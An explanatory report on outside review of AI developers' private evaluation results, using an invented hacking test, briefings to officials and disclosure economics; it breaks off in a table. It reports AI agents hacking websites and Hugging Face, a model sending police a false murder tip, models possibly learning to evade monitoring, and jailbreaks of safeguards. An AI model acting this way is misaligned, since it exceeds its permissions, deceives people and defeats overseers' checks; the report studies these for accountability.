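# Independent review of AI developers' private evaluation results

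## What are private evaluation results, and who gets to see them?

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test those models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. For instance, a tester may ask a model to break into a simulated computer network, or check whether it lies about a task it failed. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that stop or limit harmful use. The developer runs most of these tests itself, often on a model that nobody outside the company has used, and publishes part of what it finds. A private evaluation result is a test result, or the data behind one, that the developer holds and has not published in full.

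Judgements about the dangers of AI rely heavily on private evaluation results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, said evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on the safety of its models. He also said transparency in the field was "quite poor overall". NPR reported that no law required developers to admit outside evaluators as of the end of September 2026. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers do so but does not require it.

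### From transcript to release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little training break into company networks. (This example and its figures are invented.) Its staff build 50 tasks, each a small simulated network containing a hidden string of text called a "flag". The model succeeds at a task if it finds the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, uses this common format extensively, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The staff give the model ten attempts at each task, or 500 attempts in all.

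Every attempt leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, each command it issued and what the computer returned. This is the fullest record of the test that anyone will have, but it covers only the prompts, tools and time that the staff chose to give. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". It can involve better prompts, further training, software that lets the model use tools, or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. UK AISI used all of these methods and still wrote, in an account that predates February 2025, that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

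The staff read the transcripts and find that in 60 of the failed attempts, a tool crashed before the model could finish. Such faults are common. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who submit tests to run them on a leading model and check the logs by hand for tool failures and connection errors that might lower the score.

A program then gives each attempt a 1 if it found the flag and a 0 if it didn't. An attempt that got through four of five locked machines earns the same 0 as one that never got started or one that a crash cut short. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* mentions that the US government's testers are working on better measures of partial progress on hard tasks. Marking takes more judgement when the answer is a paragraph of text. AISI has language models grade such answers against a rubric from domain experts, and calibrates these graders with marks from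 human experts. Someone who sees only the recorded marks can't tell where a grader made a mistake.

The model found the flag in 190 of 500 attempts, so the staff report a score of 38 percent. They could calculate other scores from the same transcripts. Without the 60 attempts that crashed, the score is 190 of 440, or 43 percent. An attacker who fails can usually try again, so it may make more sense to count the tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. It did so on 31 of 50 tasks, or 62 percent. Results also varied by type of task. The model succeeded in 140 of 200 attempts (70 percent) on the 20 website tasks, but in 50 of 300 (17 percent) on the other 30 tasks. UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, and concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much help a model would give in others.

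Next the staff compare the score with a threshold, a capability level at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or change its plans. Developers often write thresholds in words rather than numbers, so somebody has to decide which score would count. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will settle whether a model has reached a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling out a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company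 would like.

The invented developer set its threshold at 50 percent. The score of 38 percent is below it, but another reasonable way of counting would have given 62 percent, which is above it. Readers told only that the score was "below the threshold" would not know that the result depended on the counting method. They also would not know the basis for the threshold, including how novices or professionals did on the same tasks, how long they had, and whether they could search the internet.

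So far the staff have a finding only about what the model can do. Risk also depends on who would use the model and what the safeguards would stop. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a typical assessment as examining capabilities first and then mitigations. A risk report is the written argument that connects the two. In the invented case, the report concludes that the risk of serious misuse is low. A reader who sees only that conclusion cannot tell whether it is based on the test, the safeguards, or a belief that few attackers would try.

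Managers then weigh the model's risks against the benefits of releasing it and decide whether to go ahead. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a release decision, so the version behind a published score may differ from the one customers get. In the end, the public reads that the model did not reach the developer's threshold for cyber attacks, which is true by the developer's own rule.

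### Who sees which version

The table sets out the usual channels and what each might carry of the invented test.

| Reader | Usual form | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The public | System card; redacted risk report | "Below the threshold", perhaps the 38 percent |
| A regulator | Confidential filing | The score, the argument about risk, some account of method |
| Officials and legislators | Private briefing | Whatever the developer chooses to present |
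| An outside reviewer | Unredacted report, logs, or the model itself | Anything from a summary to all 500 transcripts, depending on the agreement |
| The developer's staff | Internal records | The transcripts, the crashes, the other ways of counting |

A system card is the public document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. NPR found that details of how the developer reached its results can be scant. OpenAI writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that an assessment increasingly needs to disclose the system under test, its tools and surrounding software, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Risk reports go deeper, but developers remove some material before publishing them. In February 2026, Anthropic posted a sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and called it the "external-facing version".

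Regulators can receive more. In Europe the main one is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Briefings reach a wider group of officials and legislators, who may have no right to see the underlying documents. Some material is meant specifically for this audience. For example, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel chemical or biological weapons and share that work with policymakers, along with advice on early detection.

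Officials may also hear from their own testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. The center was renamed in 2026 and now appears on NIST's website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is in line with an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The center's staff write reports, briefings and memos for the rest of government. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the government's own findings were also out of public view.

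Two nonprofits come up most often among outside reviewers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models work on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research studies whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. What these reviewers receive varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes tests for which the company supplied early versions of models, selected results of its own and, where the test called for it, models with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the models' written reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the research company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that these extend to source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations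 with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Outside testers can also produce private results. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as the company's confidential information, including work that the tester created with them. The tester must get written approval before publishing.

Inside the company, the people who ran the test can read everything, while those above them rely on what is reported to them. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a supervisory body, some ways to ask for more information. Since April 2026, the trust has been entitled to regular briefings, can request an external review of a risk report, and can approve or reject the company's choice of reviewer.

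### Evaluation, verification, replication and audit

A developer who calls a result "independently checked" may mean quite different kinds of work. The invented test helps tell them apart.

Running the 500 attempts was an evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the claim is that the model found the flag in 38 percent of attempts, a reviewer can verify it by counting flags in the transcripts, without using the model. The count will be 190, which confirms the claim even though some attempts crashed.

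Replication means running the same test again on the same model to see whether the result recurs. It requires access to the model, the tasks and the original settings. A second result of 36 or 41 percent would not be worrying, since chance alone can move a figure from 500 attempts by a few points. But if the faulty tool crashes as often as it did before, the replication will succeed without revealing the fault.

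An audit covers more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. (The paper uses "evaluation" for the study of companies as well as models.) An auditor of the invented developer would count the flags, but also ask whether crashed attempts belong in the total, why the threshold is 50 percent, whether the safeguards in the risk report exist, and how the managers reached their decision. How much an audit can establish depends on the depth of access.

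An outsider can test a model or review the developer's own test of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's model tests under one heading and its reviews of developers' risk assessments under another. In one of the tests, in June 2025, METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone who can use a model can test it, but reviewing the developer's own work requires records that only the developer can provide.

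Outside testing and review of the developer's own results can't replace each other. Suppose an outside laboratory gives the invented model 30 hacking tasks of its own, and the model scores 55 percent. The score is useful information about the model, but it doesn't show that the developer's 38 percent was wrong, because the tasks and tools were different. A reviewer with the developer's transcripts would find the 60 crashes, but would learn nothing about a skill that none of the 50 tasks required.

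In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its testing of gpt-oss instead of running new tests themselves. It was about to release the model for anyone to download and modify, and it worried that a malicious user might retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI had simulated this with expensive retraining of its own. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked them to examine its methods and results over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected. The review probably found more than an independent test could have, though the reviewers relied on evidence that OpenAI had produced.

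Testing a finished model cannot answer some questions. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which its models had misbehaved inside the company. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that a better-behaved successor might be a worse sign, since the new model could have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought that testing before release could not settle this, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

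### Why developers keep results private

Developers have good reasons for withholding some material, and advocates of closer scrutiny mostly accept them. The most obvious reason is that the material could help people misuse a model. A transcript of a successful attack or a list of tricks that beat a filter shows readers how to do the same. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments face the same problem. UK AISI wrote that detailed study of the paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about those paths and the people who might take them.

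Test records can also reveal trade secrets. Anthropic lists its training methods and the organisations it works with among the things it redacts. Outside access also creates a security risk, because each outsider who can reach an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, adds another route through which someone could steal it. OpenAI says it attaches strict security measures to such access.

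The tests themselves need some protection, since a model that has seen the questions in training will score well for the wrong reason. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI and kept the data private to prevent this, its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

These arguments support controlling who reads the material more than they support having no outside reader at all. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. The arguments also don't apply to everything the invented developer withheld. Its attack transcripts could help an attacker, but disclosing that 60 attempts ended in a crash would do little harm to the company's secrets or security. The public cannot tell omissions that protect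 secrets or security from those that don't, because published information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

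## What do private briefings tell policymakers?

Developers sometimes tell officials and legislators in private what they won't tell the public. OpenAI and Anthropic held many such briefings in 2026, a large share of them about models that can hack. News reports usually show when a briefing took place and who gave it, but far less about its content. Journalists described warnings and demonstrations, but did not describe officials receiving the test records behind them.

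### The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview

Some officials heard about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, before the public did. On 29 March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios did not name its sources or the officials.

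Anthropic confirmed part of this when it announced the model on 7 April. A company official said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department, "a broader array of actors" and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American infrastructure against hackers. The official wouldn't say whether Anthropic had also briefed the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with the company and had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

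In heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company told senior officials across the government about the model's "full capabilities", including its uses in attack and defence, before any external release. This is the company's own description, and the contents of the meetings remain private.

About a week before the rollout, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly held a call on AI security with the heads of seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. According to heise online, CNBC based its report of the call only on two people who asked for anonymity. Anthropic confirmed that a meeting with top officials took place but declined to comment on the call.

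### Briefings of agencies and Congress

On 21 April, OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the US federal government. Most of them handled day-to-day security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* quoted two named OpenAI executives from the event. It named no source for its report that OpenAI was also starting to brief the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK), which share intelligence with the United States.

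OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes governments to get them vetted and signed up to use the model. One unnamed source said federal agencies were applying through the same process as commercial customers. OpenAI was therefore informing governments about a risk while recruiting them as users.

Around the end of April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The basic facts are well supported because a committee aide and both companies discussed the meetings with Axios for its article *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The aide said the briefings covered the new models, what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings that week with House and Senate committees,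 and one with the White House. Neither the aide nor the companies disclosed what test results the staff saw.

Members of the same committee described another briefing, in which they were shown how to use "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards a user has bypassed, to help plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger told reporters that what he had seen after "a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. A live demonstration like this is good evidence that a failure can happen, but it gives little information about how often it happens or whether the same trick works on a newer model.

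OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to Washington in July. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global public affairs, announced the trip in advance and said part of the meetings would concern new models and their effects on work (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). On 30 July, The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) confirmed that Altman had met lawmakers and listed regulation as another subject.

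### The September briefings

On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress with outside experts instead of developers. Before the event, Curi (2026) listed three speakers in *Scoop*: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legislators could therefore question someone who had studied a developer's failure without working for that developer.

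The session still left outsiders little to examine. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) explained that it was a briefing, not a formal hearing, so nobody kept minutes or testified under oath. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards. In NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards, but the public has no transcript of the evidence he gave legislators for that conclusion.

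The organiser's choices also matter when developers are absent. Sanders, who wrote a bill to pause AI development, chose speakers who were likely to share his concern. Only one Republican, Senator John Kennedy, attended.

A week later, on 23 September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council in public, where other speakers could challenge them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told governments not to accept "the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, spoke at the same meeting as the head of the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported his complaint that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because American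 ones were more restricted.

The speeches were mostly warnings and proposals, not test results. Amodei's proposals included evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess advanced models and check each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*.

### Why hold briefings in private?

Briefings are faster than a careful outside review, which can take weeks, and officials may need to act before a review is finished. When Anthropic began the Mythos rollout, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of the largest American banks and urged them to take the model seriously. The government also asked banks to use Mythos to search for flaws, according to heise online, which cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources. A warning that arrived with the published test results would have given the banks less time.

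Private briefings also allow more detail. Developers can describe a working attack to people with security clearances without teaching it to everyone else, and officials can compare developers' claims with intelligence that the developers have never seen. The chair of the House committee, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings help Congress ask "the right questions". What staff learn can also help them write better subpoenas and bills months later.

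The main objection is that the developer chooses what to present. Consider the invented developer from the previous section, whose model succeeded in 38 percent of attempts but solved 62 percent of tasks at least once. Its executives could reassure legislators by saying that the model failed more often than it succeeded, or alarm them by saying that it solved most of the tasks. Both statements are true, and someone who hears only one has no reason to suspect the other.

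Usually nobody at a private briefing can correct the presenter. The House staff heard OpenAI and Anthropic separately, so neither company could question its rival's account. Separate meetings protect trade secrets. Staff could compare the two presentations afterwards, but this would reveal disagreements only on matters both companies had raised.

Private briefings are harder to check later because they leave no public record. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than a company suggested, legislators may remember the briefing differently, and those who attended a classified session cannot freely discuss it. A company that presents different results to different committees would also be hard to catch.

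Even an accurate briefing achieves little if nobody follows it up. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, said "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time". He thought officials needed staff to take on the tasks from each meeting, combine them into policy analysis and ask operators how the threat would work in practice.

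### Who had access to Mythos?

An agency learns from a briefing what a developer believes its model can do. If it has access to the model, it can also try it on its own networks. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organisations in April but announced only 12 of them, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described concern abroad. The table shows the position in April.

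| Body | Access to Mythos | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Was using it | Two unnamed sources, in Axios |
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testers | Was reportedly testing it | Earlier reports, relayed by Axios |
| CISA | Had a briefing but no access | An Anthropic official on the briefing; two unnamed sources on access, in Axios |
| Treasury | Was negotiating for access | Axios, without a named source |
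| British intelligence | Had access through UK AISI | British agencies' own statements, relayed by Axios |
| Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries | Worried that they lacked it | Transformer, without a named source |

CISA's lack of access was awkward because the companies that run power plants, banks and water systems look to the agency for advice on threats, and it had to advise them on a model it could not try. Anthropic may not have been the only cause. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access.

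Access to the model also didn't match the government's view of the company. The NSA had the model and the main civilian cyber agency didn't, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Access seems to have depended on separate negotiations between Anthropic and parts of the government, and no published rule explains the result.

Central banks and intelligence agencies in allied countries had a similar problem. They feared that the restrictions put them at a geopolitical disadvantage, since their banks and networks would face the same attacks with less time to prepare. Anthropic had a security reason to keep the list short, but it was in effect deciding, as a private company, which governments could check its claims. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune (2026) that it was striking how much people relied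 on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

### Reasons to play danger up or down

Critics often expect developers to hide danger, most simply by saying nothing, because a frightening test result can delay a product. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Legislators who didn't already know about the incident could not have asked about it in a briefing.

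Companies can also disclose an event in mild terms. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on cases in which its models had misused outside websites, including government ones. The company wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The White House called the same activity "unauthorized and fraudulent". In one case, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic was comparing these cases with worse incidents, and its description may have been sincere. But officials who heard only that description would not have learned how the people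 affected saw the cases.

A developer can also gain from exaggerating danger. Altman accused Mythos's developer of this in April, saying that if a company wants control of AI for itself, "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that." In remarks collected by Transformer, he compared the pitch to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100m". Altman had his own interest, since OpenAI was promoting a rival cyber model to the government the same week.

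Anthropic's explanation was that defenders needed time. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would have comparable models in six to 18 months and that the security industry needed to know. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and offered up to $100 million in usage credits to the companies testing it. The credits are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic was warning of a danger to sell protection from it, although free use is also a common way to win customers.

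Later evidence supports Anthropic's warning. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Transformer concluded from UK AISI's tests that it was nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. Rivals were even closer than Graham had estimated. AISI had also tested Mythos, so the case for taking the model seriously no longer depended on Anthropic alone. This evidence doesn't show why Anthropic gave the warning, which could be both true and good marketing, but for most policy decisions it matters more whether the warning was true.

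Some briefings give a company reason to exaggerate both how powerful its model is and how well its safeguards work. An agency that may buy a cyber model wants to hear that it is powerful, while an official worried about misuse wants to hear that the safeguards work. OpenAI's presentation in April addressed both concerns, describing a capable model for vetted defenders and strong safeguards on the version for everyone else. Evidence that the model is powerful does not help show that the safeguards work.

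Officials who hear repeated warnings can also tire of the people giving them, and may then ignore a warning that is correct. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by 24 October.

### When regulators depend on companies for information

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Lobbying and the prospect of industry jobs can cause it, but so can depending on the industry for information. Even if every official acts honestly, an agency that learns about AI mainly from developers may adopt their view of which dangers matter, how to measure them and which rules are reasonable.

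California's warning about Mythos shows how such dependence begins. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a security bulletin dated 28 April, describes the model's dangers. The description relied partly on Palo Alto Networks, a security company that was relaying what Anthropic had said and was one of its launch partners for the model. A local official reading the bulletin would see a government document, but much of its content had come from the developer through a business partner.

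The companies that brief policymakers also advise them on the rules. Altman's July visit came as US officials were finishing a framework for safety reviews. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was in Washington the week before to promote his own plan for a regulator. Claims Journal reported that a proposal Bessent had helped develop resembled Hassabis's plan. The resemblance doesn't prove that Hassabis shaped the proposal, and good ideas can come from industry, but it shows why officials need a source of facts other than companies promoting their own plans.

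However, regulatory capture alone doesn't explain the US government's actions in 2026. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 at the government's request before releasing it. After the October disclosures, the White House said that companies must report incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The demand covers only incidents, so it doesn't give officials a general right to see evaluation results.

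### How to make a briefing checkable

The October disclosures include a small example of a claim specific enough for officials to check. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public web form. The department had its own records of the form. An official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. If Anthropic had said only that a model had "interacted with some government websites", the department would have had little to look for.

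Claims about a model's abilities are harder to check, because the developer usually holds all the records. Officials can still ask for the claims in writing. A useful statement gives the version of the model, the number of tasks and attempts, the tools the model had, the score and the date. For example, Anthropic said Mythos reproduced software flaws and built working exploits on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases. An official would want to know how many cases there were, who chose them, and whether the software had the protections a real target would have. Officials can then compare the written answers with what the company later publishes or tells another committee.

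The next thing to request is the data behind the claims. In the invented test, that means all 500 transcripts, since a summary prepared for the meeting would probably leave out the crashes. Few congressional offices have staff who could read that many hacking transcripts, and all of them would have trouble storing the transcripts securely.

An outside reviewer should receive the same material that officials receive in a private briefing, along with the underlying records. The reviewer can then check whether the presentation matches the records and tell officials what the developer left out. The reviewer must be able to report to those officials without the developer's approval. None of this has to be public, since a reviewer with a security clearance can attend a classified briefing.

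With GPT-5.5, the British government had a clear written claim and a skilled reviewer, but it still had to take OpenAI's word about the safeguards on the version customers would use. UK AISI tested the model's safeguards before release and found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. Transformer reported that AISI could not verify the final configuration.

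These steps need not delay an urgent warning. A developer can brief officials on the day it finds a danger, leave a written statement, and give the reviewer the records over the following weeks. Officials could act on the warning at once and change their response if the records don't support it.

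## How much can be inferred from results the developer selects?

Officials at a private briefing usually see only the results the developer chose to show. Economists have studied similar situations since the early 1980s, mostly with salespeople, prosecutors and company managers in the developer's place. In their models, a sender who knows more than the receiver tries to influence the receiver's decision. How much the receiver can learn depends on whether they can check the sender's claims and whether they would notice a missing result.

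### Claims that officials cannot check

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a sender can make without expense or penalty and that the receiver cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will reveal only the broad range in which the truth lies. Communication can be more precise when their interests are closer.

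Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. Officials want the strictness of their precautions to match the danger, while the developer wants precautions 10 points looser. If officials believed exact figures, a developer whose model was at 60 would report 50. Officials would expect this and add the 10 points back, so the developer would report an even lower figure, and officials could no longer infer the danger from exact figures.

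A vaguer statement can still be credible. If both sides care much more about large errors in the precautions than small ones, the most the developer can convey is whether the danger is above or below 70. Officials then set precautions at the middle of the range, which is 85 if the developer says "above" and 35 if it says "below". A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the developer wanted precautions 25 or more points looser, officials would learn nothing from its statements.

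Cheap talk also fails when the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth is, as Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*. A developer that wants to release its model regardless of the test results is in this position, so its unsupported assurance that the model is safe shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Few real briefings are such a pure case. Developers also have reasons to avoid a disaster, and a company caught in a false statement can lose officials' trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and fully checkable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A second sender can also help. Sobel notes that honest reports are possible when two senders know the same facts and neither is too biased. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly know about their own models, so a briefing from one is only a weak check on the other.

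### When silence is bad news

Officials can learn much more from facts they can check. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples, who may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples.

If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by disclosing the true number. Economists call this "unravelling". The seller with the best product discloses first, then the next best, until buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has the worst product.

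Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with a fixed number of facts about a product. He noted that the result assumes the buyer can check both the facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that others study the case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has.

Later economists found that unravelling fails there. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it accepts outside investors. The fund later publishes part of its trading record. Investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can leave out early losses by starting the record at a later date. However long the published record is, investors can't rule out that a worse period came before it. They will trust the record less, but they can't conclude that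 the manager hid losses, because the fund may not have traded any earlier.

Even a listener who knows what is missing may not get full disclosure. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts, and found that the salesman can present only the most favourable ones. An hour-long briefing imposes a similar limit.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses another problem, which arises when the receiver has only a few possible decisions. Suppose a buyer will pay a fixed price for a box if it holds 60 apples on average. Sellers with anything from 20 to 100 apples can all write "at least 20" and make the sale, since those boxes average 60. The seller with 100 apples gains nothing by proving more, so the buyer sometimes gets 20. Similarly, if officials only decide whether to permit a release, a developer with excellent results has little reason to disclose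 more than approval requires, which makes a short report from a developer with worse results look normal.

### Choosing the test

Someone can influence a decision without lying or hiding anything, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, but the judge knows how it works and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

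Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for this judge to convict, so 60 defendants are convicted.

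The judge understands everything and reasons correctly, but the investigation hasn't helped her. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. A developer that designs its own test and sets its own threshold could similarly choose a test just strict enough to satisfy officials. Publishing every result would not make that test more informative.

### What officials at a briefing do not know

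The judge at least knows what the prosecutor investigated, Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. But officials at a private briefing usually don't know which tests the developer ran, how many times it ran them or what it changed between attempts. If the briefing contains no result for biological weapons, officials can infer little from that, because the model may have failed the test, the developer may not have run one, or it may have left the result out for security reasons.

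Checking the results a developer presents won't reveal whether it left others out. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can prove that each reported result is genuine but can't prove that there are no others.

Uncertainty about how many private tests the sender could have run can also hurt the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who commits to one public test and can then run more in private, showing only the results that help. If the receiver knows the maximum number of private tests, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many and disclosing all the results. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the maximum, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure, the sender does worse than if it could commit to disclosing everything,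 because receivers discount its good results when they suspect it is hiding bad ones.

Developers with good results therefore have their own reason to want a way to prove that their reports are complete. The written statement that officials request at a briefing would help more if it listed every test run on the model and declared the list complete. A reviewer could then search the developer's computer logs for missing tests.

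### How selection changes the odds

An example with invented figures shows how much these problems can matter. Suppose that 20 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models but also 10 percent of safe ones. Officials hear that a particular model passed.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 20 percent to 2.7 percent (20 of 740).

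Now suppose the developer ran five variants of the test, with different prompts and tools, and reported only one that the model passed. Assume for now that the variants make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five flag a dangerous model is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The other 41 percent of dangerous models, 82 of the 200, pass at least one variant, as do practically all the safe ones.

Finally, suppose the developer ran the test only once but with weak elicitation, so that it detected 50 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent. The test would then miss 100 dangerous models. This is a realistic worry, given UK AISI's doubts about its own elicitation. The table shows the results, and its last row combines both problems.

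| What lies behind the reported pass | Dangerous models that get one | Safe models that get one | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
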